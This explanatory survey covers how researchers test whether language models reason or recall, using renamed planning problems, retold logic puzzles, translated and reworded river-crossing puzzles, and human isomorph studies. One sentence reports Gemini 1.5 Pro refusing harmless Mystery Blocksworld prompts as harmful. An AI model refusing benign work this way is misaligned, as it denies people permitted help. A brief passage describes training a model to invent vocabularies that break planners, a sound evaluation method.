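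A later experiment found drops with much less sign of recall. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten versions of every text in which invented people, places, companies, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. Hand-written constraints kept the texts coherent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. (GSM-Symbolic had earlier varied names and numbers in school maths problems.)

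All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the invented texts when a question needed reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any model on any kind of question was 15.7%. The models' wrong answers were seldom the real-world ones. If the models had been reciting facts, they should have given those answers, just as GPT-4 wrote "May" and "June". Familiar material apparently helps a model reason about a text even when that material doesn't supply the answer.

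In a river-crossing test, it is useful to record which wrong answer a model gives, because different errors can have different causes. If the puzzle uses a lynx, a hare and a lettuce but the model's plan mentions a goat, this shows that the model is recalling the original puzzle. Moving the goat first after a role swap is weaker evidence of recall. A plan that leaves out a return trip could come from losing track of the steps.

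### Planning problems in disguise

The longest series of renaming results comes from Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a given arrangement of stacks. As in the river crossing, every move has conditions and changes what is possible next. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names. Picking up a block from the table becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", placing it on another block becomes "overcome" and taking it off becomes "feast". A block in the hand is in "pain", and a block that rests on another "craves" it. The prompt states the conditions and effects of every action, so a solver can find a plan from the rules alone.

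In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested language models on 600 such problems with three to five blocks. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 with the normal names and one with the disguised names. No model before OpenAI's o1 reached 5% on the disguised problems. Telling GPT-4 which disguised word stood for which normal one raised its score only to 10%. Translating the problem, solving it and translating the answer back should have brought the score near the 35% it reached with the normal names. GPT-4 may have lacked a general method for solving the translated problem, or it may have been unable to complete all three steps in a single direct answer.

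The o1-preview model solved 587 of the 600 problems with normal names and 317 with misleading ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried random strings of letters, in case the misleading words had leaked into the training data, and the number fell to 224. They switched to a formal notation at the same time, so the strings may not account for the whole drop. The misleading words also led Gemini 1.5 Pro to refuse the Mystery Blocksworld prompts, on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

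The gap narrowed with later models and nearly closed for the best one tested. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models each task twice, once with normal names and once with random strings replacing the names of all actions, properties and objects. A program checked the plans.

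| Model | Tasks | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld problems | 210 | 1 |
| o1-preview | the same 600 | 587 | 317 (misleading words), 224 (random strings) |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 tasks of eight kinds | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | the same 360 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | the same 360 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | the same 360 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | the same 360 | 245 | 231 |

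A leading conventional planning program, which is unaffected by names, solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to that when the names were random strings, though it wrote much more working than it did with normal names.

These results can't come from recalling published plans, because the tasks were new, but template matching is harder to rule out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working shows that it consistently identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, and never identified the other four. For instance, it recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, with every word replaced. When the names were removed, its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the four kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it didn't.

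The model lost seven in each group. If it had relied on recognising old problems, it should have lost more in the group where it recognised none. The comparison is rough, since the groups contain different problems and a model might recognise one without writing that it had. Corrêa and colleagues also report that in Blocksworld the model often unstacked everything onto the table and built the goal from scratch, a well-known method that works whatever the names are.

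In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names each time. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. Only the names changed, so they must have caused the decline, although 40 problems are too few to trust the small differences. Debnath and colleagues also counted an action as a failure if it used a name from outside the renamed problem. Some of the failures could therefore be mistakes in copying odd words, as in *Lomekwi*, rather than in planning.

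In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent vocabularies and rewarded it whenever a target model's plan failed. The resulting names cut planning success by over 70%. This suggests that the weakness persists, but it doesn't measure how well a model copes with names that weren't chosen to confuse it. The same problem arises if a tester tries several sets of invented words on the river crossing and reports only the set that breaks the model.

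### Re-spelled languages

Changing names can also take away knowledge that a solver might fairly use. In linguistics olympiads, school students get sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate more. A language model may already know the language. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) re-spelled the foreign words in 82 problems from the UK olympiad by exchanging letters consistently throughout each problem.

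Khouja and colleagues had to write separate rules for swapping letters in each problem, because a careless swap can make a problem unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "lacking" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel before it. The vowels pair up as e and i, o and u, ö and ü, and a and ı, and a student has to notice the pairs to choose the right ending. The rules therefore allowed these vowels to be swapped only as whole pairs. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the rewritten problems and found that the same steps still solved them.

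The best models scored about 0.59 on the original spelling, where 1 means every answer is exactly right. With the new spellings, the top score was 0.48, by GPT-5. Memorised answers don't seem to be the main reason for the drop. Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, and the scores of the models they tested fell about as much on those.

Knowledge of the languages explains the results better. On the harder problems, the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. GPT-4o could also answer some original questions after the testers removed the information needed to solve them. For example, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

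Awkward tokens might also explain why models do worse on re-spelled problems, since re-spelled words break up in unusual ways. To test this, Khouja and colleagues made the multilingual model Aya-23-35B read the words letter by letter. Its score on the re-spelled problems fell from 0.050 to 0.035, so splitting the words evenly didn't help. But the model could hardly solve the problems in any form, and a stronger one might give a different result.

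They also tested people, which few renaming studies do. They gave each of 172 volunteers one of six easy problems, in either its original or a re-spelled version. Volunteers given the re-spelled version did 5.7% worse, and reasoning models dropped 5.8% on the same six problems. The volunteers were not recalling memorized olympiad answers, so a drop of that size is no reason to conclude that a model was. To interpret a small drop on the blurple puzzle, a tester would likewise need to know how much worse people do on the renamed version.

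### Seven stories and two kinds of logic

*Beyond Memorization*, by Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, is the most systematic test of how models handle retold puzzles. In its version of Muddy Children, ten children can each see every forehead but their own. Their father tells them that at least a certain number of them are muddy, then asks in repeated rounds whether they know if they are muddy.

Suppose he announces that at least one child is muddy, and in the first round the muddy children say they know while the clean ones say they don't. In the second round, a child who sees one muddy forehead can conclude that their own is clean. If it were muddy, the other muddy child would have seen it and could not have been sure in the first round.

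The model plays one of the ten children. Gabay and colleagues always question the model in the first round in which it has enough information to answer, so the right answer is "yes" or "no", and the model can't copy it from earlier rounds. They wrote the puzzle as three classic stories and four new ones. In the Olympic story, for example, a coach gives each gymnast a sheet that shows who else has reached the final. Every story has 100 puzzles in which everyone sees everyone else and 100 in which people see only a random selection of the others, for a total of 1,400 puzzles. The numbers are the same in every story, so only the wording differs.

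Gabay and colleagues tested nine models. Five did about as well as guessing on ordinary Muddy Children, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 46%, and the main analysis leaves them out. The format may partly explain these low scores, because the prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, which handicaps any model that doesn't reason before it replies. The other four are reasoning models. Their scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the puzzles whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no". The last column gives the comparison from the two-by-two plan, which is the gain from a new story under the changed logic minus the gain under the original logic.

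| Model | Everyone visible, classic stories | Everyone visible, new stories | Some visible, classic stories | Some visible, new stories | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.15 |

When everyone was visible, three of the four models did as well in the new stories as in the classic ones, and GPT-5-nano did only slightly worse, so these models didn't need the famous wording. When only some people were visible, all four did far worse.

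Gabay and colleagues conclude that models can still match the puzzle to a known template after the story is changed. When everyone sees everyone else, a short formula gives the answer. If *k* children are muddy and the father has said that at least *q* are, the muddy children know their own state in round *k* − *q* + 1 and the clean ones a round later. A model that recognises the muddy children puzzle in the story of the gymnasts and their sheets can apply this formula without working out who knows what. When people see only some of the others, no such formula exists, and the model has to derive the answer.

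But the puzzles with partial views might simply be harder. Their announcement is always "at least eight", which leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 possible combinations of marked and unmarked people. The solver has to work out who would have known what in each combination, given ten different views, and repeat this over the rounds. Gabay and colleagues accept that these puzzles are more complex, but reply that the same procedure, ruling out combinations one by one, solves both kinds. That is true, but the procedure takes many more steps when there is no shortcut. A model that derived every answer from the rules would therefore have more chances to make a mistake, whether or not it also knew a template.

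The fall in scores between the two kinds of puzzle is therefore weak evidence for template matching. The differences between stories are more useful, because the logic is the same and difficulty can't explain them. On partial views, GPT-5 scored 0.34 in the classic stories and 0.56 in the new ones. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the classic stories trigger misleading associations, as we would expect if the model sometimes applied the familiar solution where it no longer fits. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 0.28 to 0.08, which they take as a sign that it relied on recognisable templates. Both explanations are plausible, but together they let template matching account equally well for a gain or a loss, so neither result is a strong test of it.

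The wrong answers could help to decide between the two explanations. A model that applies the old formula to a puzzle with partial views should give the formula's answer. One that fails partway through a long derivation should make more varied mistakes or answer "I don't know". Random choices between "yes" and "no" would score about 0.5, so they can't explain GPT-5-nano's 0.08. It may well have answered "I don't know" most of the time.

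The other way to decide is to change whether the template fits while keeping the amount of work about the same. The two five-item river crossings come close to this. Both need a two-place boat and seven crossings, but only the one without the conflict between B and D follows the old pattern. Presenting each puzzle once with letters and once as a story about schoolchildren would test template matching with much less interference from differences in difficulty.

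## Translating the puzzle into another language

Translating the river-crossing puzzle changes every word but leaves the correct moves the same. A model that works from the rules should therefore solve it in any language it can read, while one that relies on wording it has seen before may give different answers in different languages.

### Why a correct answer proves little

Textbooks and websites give the puzzle and its solution in many languages, so a model that gets the puzzle in German or Russian can reproduce a published solution in that language.

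Choosing a language with no published solution doesn't rule out recall either, because a model can use what it memorised in one language to answer questions in another. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained models on translated test questions and then tested them on the English originals. The models' scores rose by 5 to 10% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and by more on a set of maths questions. Training on French, German, Italian and Spanish translations raised scores more than training on Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones.

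Translated test sets have often leaked into training data too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) checked seven models for signs of this in each language. It found them in 45.5% of the model-language pairs for MGSM, a set of school maths problems in eleven languages, and in 67.9% for PAWS-X, a test of judging whether two similar sentences mean the same thing.

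Reasoning mode gives a model another way to reach the English solution. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a model may answer correctly while reasoning in a language other than the prompt's. Telling the model which language to think in doesn't reliably prevent this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that, when told to think in the prompt's language, every model did so less than a fifth of the time for Bengali and Yoruba. A model may therefore translate a Yoruba puzzle into English before solving it, so testers should record the language of its reasoning.

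### When the model misreads the question

In a language with little text online, a wrong answer may only mean that the model misread the prompt. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, measured how much of the gap between languages comes from misreading. They inserted a correct English translation at the start of the model's working, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue from there. These are the percentages of maths problems that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved:

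| Language of the question | School problems | With English translation inserted | Competition problems | With English translation inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 95.2 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 | 40.8 | 50.1 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 | 28.8 | 50.4 |

Most of the Swahili gap disappeared once the model had the English text. In one Swahili problem about oranges, the model had written in its working that the question was confusing, then ignored the condition that one orange was bad. Kang and colleagues also checked whether the model had solved the problems but garbled its answers in Swahili. Taking the answers from the working instead of the final replies made almost no difference.

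The model might also have done better in English because the text resembled problems in its training data, and the experiment can't distinguish this from better comprehension. This would be a serious flaw with the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, since the English translation contains the words that trigger the famous solution. The control is reliable only on a version of the puzzle for which the published answer is wrong.

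### Preparing and scoring a translated puzzle

The solution is to translate a role swap. Here is the version with the cabbage in both conflicts, in German:

> Ein Bauer muss einen Wolf, eine Ziege und einen Kohlkopf über einen Fluss bringen. Das Boot trägt den Bauern und nur eines der drei. Der Bauer darf den Wolf nicht mit dem Kohlkopf allein lassen und den Kohlkopf nicht mit der Ziege. Wie bringt er alle drei hinüber?

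In the German role swap, the cabbage (*Kohlkopf*) has to cross first. A model that recites the German solution will take the goat (*Ziege*) first, and so will one that translates the prompt into English and recites the English solution. The tester needs the original and the role swap in both languages, four prompts in all. The English role swap shows whether the model can handle the changed roles at all.

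A fluent speaker, preferably a professional translator, should write or correct the translation. A second fluent speaker who hasn't seen the English then translates it back, and the tester checks that the forbidden pairs and the size of the boat match the intended ones. This back-translation is especially important for a role swap, because a translator may mistake the rule about the wolf and the cabbage for an error and "correct" it.

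Grammar can also give away part of the answer. If an English sentence refers to one of the items as "it", the reader has to work out which one. A German translation has to use *er* or *sie*, and *sie* can only mean the goat, because the words for wolf and cabbage are masculine. Repeating the noun avoids the problem.

Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) faced similar problems when they translated the templates for 94 kinds of computer-generated puzzle into 13 languages for *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*. Some English templates formed plurals by adding an "s", which fails in many languages, so they rewrote phrases like "3 tigers" as "tiger: 3". They left out ten tasks that depend on English, such as turning one word into another by changing one letter at a time. A language model drafted the translations, and in ten of the languages two native speakers rated samples of the finished puzzles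 for logical errors and unnatural wording.

Qwen3-14B solved 54.2% of the easier puzzles in English and 40.9% in Swahili. No native speaker had checked the Swahili, so faulty translations may account for some of that gap. But native speakers had checked the Korean, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, still had its lowest score in that language, 36.7% compared with 49.2% in English.

The tester also needs to know whether the model can read the prompt. In a separate session, the tester can give it the role swap in the test language and ask which pairs the farmer must not leave alone and how many items fit in the boat. The original puzzle is unsuitable because a model could answer from memory. If the model gets the rules right but still moves the goat first, misreading is an unlikely explanation. Its plan is little evidence of how it reasons if it gets the rules wrong.

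Finally, the tester should score the moves rather than the wording. Dobler and colleagues translated the answer words along with the questions, so "True" became "Vero" in Italian. A program that looks only for "True" would mark a correct Italian answer wrong. For the river crossing, the prompt can number the wolf, goat and cabbage 1, 2 and 3 in every language and ask for a list of what the farmer takes on each trip, with 0 if he takes nothing. A program can then check the plan without processing any German text. The German puzzle above has two shortest solutions, 3 0 1 3 2 0 3 and 3 0 2 3 1 0 3, so a model that gives one in English and the other in German should not be marked as inconsistent.

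### Consistency across "senses"

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, used translation to test understanding without an answer key. They took the idea from Gottlob Frege and Ludwig Wittgenstein. In 1892 Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, but both refer to Venus. Wittgenstein tied the meaning of language to its use in the world. Someone who understands different expressions for the same thing should give the same answers whichever expression a question uses. Ohmer and colleagues use "sense" loosely, counting a translation or paraphrase as another sense of the same question.

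Their follow-up, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. Give the model *n* questions and record its answers *r*₁ to *r*ₙ.
2. Have the same model translate or paraphrase the questions.
3. Give it the new versions in separate requests and record the answers *r*\*₁ to *r*\*ₙ.
4. Calculate the consistency, *C* = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*rᵢ*, *r*\**ᵢ*), where *f* is 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't.

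The model makes its own translations so that nobody can blame an inconsistency on an outside translator's reading of the question. Each translation is also new, so it can't have been in the training data. (The original question can, and a model might still recall its answer across languages.)

A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. But if it scores 80% in one language and 60% in the other, at least 20% of its answers must differ, so its consistency can't exceed 80%. A model that scores 100% in both languages is also 100% consistent, but it may have learned the answers separately in each. Strong models could easily score 100% in both languages on the ordinary wolf puzzle.

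The model they tested, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old, so its scores are history. The 2023 experiment used PAWS-X and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When GPT-3.5 answered the same English prompts twice, its answers agreed 99% of the time on PAWS-X and 98% on XNLI. After translation they agreed far less often. The table gives some of the results, including those for translating only the instructions or only the sentences to be judged:

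| Task and direction | Everything translated | Instructions only | Sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, English to German | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| PAWS-X, English to Chinese | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| XNLI, English to German | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| XNLI, German to English | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Translating the instructions tests whether the model still understands what it has to do, while translating the sentences tests whether it can still do it. GPT-3.5 had trouble with both, and which caused more trouble depended on the task. In the 2024 experiment, translating the long XNLI instructions into German reduced consistency to 57.9%, while translating only the sentences reduced it to 88.5%. On a reading-comprehension test with simple instructions, consistency was 94.1% when the instructions were translated and 84.7% when only the sentences were.

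Ohmer and colleagues then checked whether bad translations caused the inconsistency. Native speakers judged the translated instructions largely correct. Counting only the best translations of the questions changed consistency by less than three points either way, and replacing the model's translations with human ones lowered it in six of seven cases. The model was also capable of doing better on German questions. In their XNLI tests, its accuracy rose from 48% on the German version to 65% when it first translated everything into English.

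They also argue that shared mistakes are better evidence of a common understanding than shared correct answers, because a model is unlikely to learn the same mistake separately in two languages. GPT-3.5's wrong answers stayed the same less often than its right ones when the question was translated. On PAWS-X from Chinese to English, 82% of the right answers stayed the same, compared with 52% of the wrong ones. They conclude that the model had learned some of its right answers separately in each language. Another possibility is that the model was less certain when it was wrong, so any change of wording could change its answer. Asking the same question twice wouldn't reveal this uncertainty, because they ran the model at a setting that makes it give its most probable answer nearly every time.

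A more direct test used questions about the birth years of writers and the headquarters of companies from different countries. GPT-3.5 generally did better when the language of the question matched the country. For instance, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost four points higher in Dutch than its average across all the languages. The facts were the same in every language, so the model's ability to recall them depended partly on the language of the question.

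A tester could split the river-crossing puzzle in the same way, with the rules in Swahili and the request for a plan in English, or the reverse. Having the model translate the puzzle is riskier, because it might restore the usual rules when translating a version with swapped roles, or solve the puzzle instead of translating it. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the reading-comprehension questions when asked to paraphrase them. The tester therefore has to read the translation before using the model's answer.

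### Later results on facts, arithmetic and logic

Arora, Merugu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, asked older models 88,334 factual questions in English, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Hindi. An early Claude model dated the founding of Timbuktu to about 1400 in English, 1100 in German and about 1230 in Portuguese. Depending on the model and the language, 17.3 to 57.5% of answers contradicted the English one. The rate was lowest for Claude 3 Sonnet when it was given questions in English and asked to answer in German, and highest for XGLM-7.5B, an open model, when the questions were translated into Hindi.

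The prompts contained no rules to reason from, so these conflicts show how much recall, rather than reasoning, depends on language. Arora and colleagues also trained a model on facts about invented people and things, each in only one language, and found that the facts carried over better between languages with similar grammar and the same script. They suggest that when a model gives the same answer about a famous fact in two very different languages, it is probably because the training data contained the fact in both. A model could easily give the same answer to the wolf puzzle in two languages for the same reason.

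*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* used its edits and paraphrases to separate recall from reasoning in eleven languages. It started from MGSM problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without any written working, and each edit changed a single number. These are some of the results for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Language | Number changed, old answer given: no working | With working | Reworded, correct answer given: no working | With working |
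|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |
| Telugu | 33% | 18% | 76% | 78% |

The correct answer stayed the same in about a tenth of the edited problems, so the first two columns overstate how often the model relied on memory. It still seems to have recalled some answers in every language, though less often when it could write out its working. In Telugu it gave the old answer no more often than in English but did much worse on the reworded problems. Poor understanding of Telugu would explain that better than recall, although the model may also have guessed some of the original answers correctly.

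In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) wrote a program that produces new Zebra puzzles, the logic grids that Beyer and Reed also used, in nine Germanic languages. Fluent speakers reviewed the text. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 40 of 100 large puzzles in English and 33 of 100 in Danish. This seven-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, so the result is compatible with no difference or with one of about 20 points.

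The best recent models score nearly as well in one widely used language as in another. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, gave six models 500 problems from each of three test sets in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Claude Opus 4.6's scores in its best and worst languages differed by only 1.6 to 4.4 points, depending on the test set. The much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 73.6% in English and 57.6% in Hindi on one set.

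The models' written reasoning varied more than their scores. Even when both answers were correct, the steps behind them often differed in content or order. To see how much of this was ordinary variation, Sun and colleagues had two of the other models answer English paraphrases of the same questions. In 272 of 337 cases, the two English explanations were more alike than explanations in English and another language. Different explanations can both be valid, which is another reason to score the farmer's moves rather than the explanation.

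### What models share internally across languages

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it processes different languages in the same way. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic describes giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the phrase "the opposite of small" in several languages and looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in English, French and Chinese. They activated a feature for largeness, and the model then expressed that concept in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

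*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found circuits shared across languages even in models trained without a dominant language, so these circuits don't arise only because most training text is in English. It also found that altering a few features in the final layers could change the language of a model's output.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it is puzzling for models to make more mistakes in other languages if so much of the processing is shared. The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because a model can misread a Swahili question before the shared processing begins. This fits the study of multilingual arithmetic, where the model's internal states for German problems stayed close to those for the same problems in English, even when the answer was wrong, while those for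 Swahili problems were less similar.

Shared features don't show whether a model derived its answer to the wolf puzzle. A memorised solution and a general method for solving such puzzles could both be stored in a form that works in every language, and a model might use both at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model worked out that the state was Texas and then that the capital was Austin, but a direct shortcut to the answer was also active. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

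Researchers could run a similar experiment on the river crossing by looking for features that represent the item that can't be left alone with either of the others, replacing the goat with the cabbage in those features, and checking whether the model's first move changes. But tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours, and a model in reasoning mode may write thousands of words before it gives a plan.

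## Rewording the rules with equivalent logic

Translating the river-crossing puzzle keeps the meaning of each sentence, while an equivalent rewording replaces a rule with a different statement that rules out exactly the same arrangements. The valid plans stay the same, but it may become harder or easier to work out what the rules allow.

### Deriving the new wordings

Two statements are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same cases. Here the cases are the 16 arrangements of the farmer and his three items, so a tester can check any rewording by going through them all.

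Let F, W, G and C be the banks where the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage are. The rule about the wolf and the goat is then

if W = G, then F = G.

To form the contrapositive of an "if … then" statement, swap its two halves and negate both. The result is always equivalent to the original:

if F ≠ G, then W ≠ G.

Both versions exclude only the arrangements in which the wolf and the goat are on one bank and the farmer is on the other. The table lists two more equivalent forms.

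| Form | In symbols | In a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Usual conditional | if W = G, then F = G | If the wolf and the goat are on the same bank, the farmer must be there too. |
| Contrapositive | if F ≠ G, then W ≠ G | If the farmer and the goat are on opposite banks, the wolf and the goat must be on opposite banks too. |
| Alternatives | W ≠ G or F = G | The wolf and the goat must be on opposite banks, or the farmer must be with the goat, or both. |
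| Denied combination | not (W = G and F ≠ G) | The wolf and the goat must never share a bank while the farmer is on the other one. |

The words "or both" matter because "or" in everyday English often means one or the other but not both. On that reading, the farmer could not take the goat across first, because the goat would then be both with the farmer and on the opposite bank from the wolf.

The rule about the goat and the cabbage has the same four forms, with C in place of W. In the contrapositive form, both rules start from the same condition, so they can share it: if F ≠ G, then W ≠ G and C ≠ G. There are only two banks, so if the farmer and the wolf are both on a different bank from the goat, they are on the same bank as each other. The same goes for the cabbage, which gives

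if F ≠ G, then W = F and C = F.

In words, if the farmer and the goat are apart, the wolf and the cabbage must be with the farmer. This is the same as saying that the goat must be either with the farmer or alone.

We can check this by counting the arrangements the reworded rule allows. If the farmer is with the goat, the two of them can be on either bank and the wolf and the cabbage can each be anywhere, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the farmer and the goat are apart, the goat can be on either bank and everything else is fixed, which makes 2 more. The total is ten, the same ten arrangements that the usual rules allow.

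The tester has to compare the arrangements, not just count them, because the wrong rules can give the right total. A careless writer might swap the halves of each rule without negating them, which gives "if F = G, then W = G" and "if F = G, then C = G". These rules also allow ten arrangements, but a different ten, and the puzzle then has no solution. The wolf and the cabbage have to be with the goat whenever the farmer is, both before and after a trip, so the goat could only cross if all three crossed together, and the boat can't carry them all.

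The merged rule also depends on the setting. If the story had an island in the river, the farmer could be on the near bank, the goat on the far bank and the wolf on the island. The two usual rules allow this, but the merged rule doesn't.

With two banks, the merged rule is equivalent to the usual ones, but it makes the puzzle much easier. If the farmer left the goat behind on the first crossing, the wolf and the cabbage would both have to be with him on the far bank. The boat holds only one of them, so the goat has to go first. Similar reasoning settles crossing 4, where people tend to get stuck. The farmer is on the far bank with the wolf and the goat and has to go back. If he left the goat there, the wolf would have to return with him, undoing the previous trip, so he takes the goat. A model that fails with the usual rules and succeeds with the merged one may have succeeded only because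 the new wording gave it a hint.

### Four lamps and no story

A tester can also keep the logic and remove the farmer, the river and everything in the boat:

> Four lamps, numbered 1 to 4, are off. On every turn you must switch lamp 1, and you may also switch one other lamp if it was in the same state as lamp 1 before the turn. After every turn, if lamps 2 and 3 are in the same state, lamp 1 must be in that state too. The same applies to lamps 3 and 4. How can you get all four lamps on?

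Lamp 1 is the farmer, lamps 2, 3 and 4 are the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, and "on" means the far bank. One shortest solution is to switch lamps 1 and 3; then 1 alone; 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 1 and 4; 1 alone; and 1 and 3. These switches correspond to the seven crossings in the medieval solution.

This version is a retelling as well as an equivalent rewording, and very little in it should remind a model of the famous puzzle. Like the classroom version, it must state a rule that the original leaves to common sense. The farmer can't pick up a cabbage from the other bank, so a lamp can change only if it was in the same state as lamp 1. The model has to remember this rule and apply it on every turn, so it might fail on the lamps because of the extra work rather than because it has no template to follow.

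### What disguised puzzles do to people

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1970s. They call two puzzles isomorphs if their arrangements and legal moves match one for one, as those of the lamps and the river crossing do. Most of the research uses the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves disks of different sizes between three pegs. With three disks there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 legal arrangements. Two of its isomorphs are about monsters holding globes:

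| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move | Put one disk on another peg | Pass one globe to another monster | Change the size of one monster's globe |
| What can move | Only the top disk on a peg | Only the larger globe, if a monster holds two | Only the larger monster's globe, if two globes are the same size |
| Where it can go | Not onto a smaller disk | Not to a monster with a larger globe | Not to the size of a larger monster's globe |

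Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, review the results. In a series of studies that included one from 1977, Hayes and Simon found that Monster Change took people about twice as long as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of isomorphs, and the hardest took 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary Tower of Hanoi. The average times were 29.4 minutes and 1.8 minutes. (Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, credit a very similar pair of times to the 1977 study.)

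The puzzles have the same number of arrangements and the same shortest solutions, so neither property can explain the difference. Kotovsky and his colleagues attribute the difference to the load on working memory. In Monster Move, people judged a move quickly when they only had to compare two globes held by one monster, and more slowly when the globes belonged to different monsters. In Monster Change, they had to imagine a globe at its new size before they could compare it. People spent most of their time making slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they could plan two moves ahead and finished in about a minute in either version.

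Kotovsky and Kushmerick built this explanation into a computer program whose working memory held about five items. It made roughly as many legal and illegal moves as people did. Lewis and Spoor suggest instead that people have trouble picturing the size changes because solid objects don't normally change size. Their subjects solved Monster Change in about half the time when they could click on the globes on a screen instead of working on paper, although only six people used paper.

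In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) varied how many rules people had to remember. Eighteen students solved three versions of the Tower of Hanoi with the same three rules. With oranges on plates, they had to memorise all three. With rings on poles, they had to memorise only two, because the poles made it impossible to pull out a ring from under another. With stacked cups of coffee, they had to memorise only one, because putting a small cup on a large one would also spill the coffee. The orange version was the hardest and the coffee version the easiest, though the difference between the rings and the cups was too small to be reliable. Nobody broke a rule that was built into the objects. The lamp puzzle is like the orange version because it turns something the reader would take for granted into one more rule to remember.

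Solving one version of a puzzle doesn't help much with another at first. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had practised on a version that involved moving objects did no better on their first attempt at one that involved changing their sizes, and practice helped only by the third attempt. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people twelve problems in each of three versions, all with a similar screen layout. Practice on one version sped up the next, but only two people could accurately describe what the versions had in common. Monster Move was still harder than the Tower of Hanoi.

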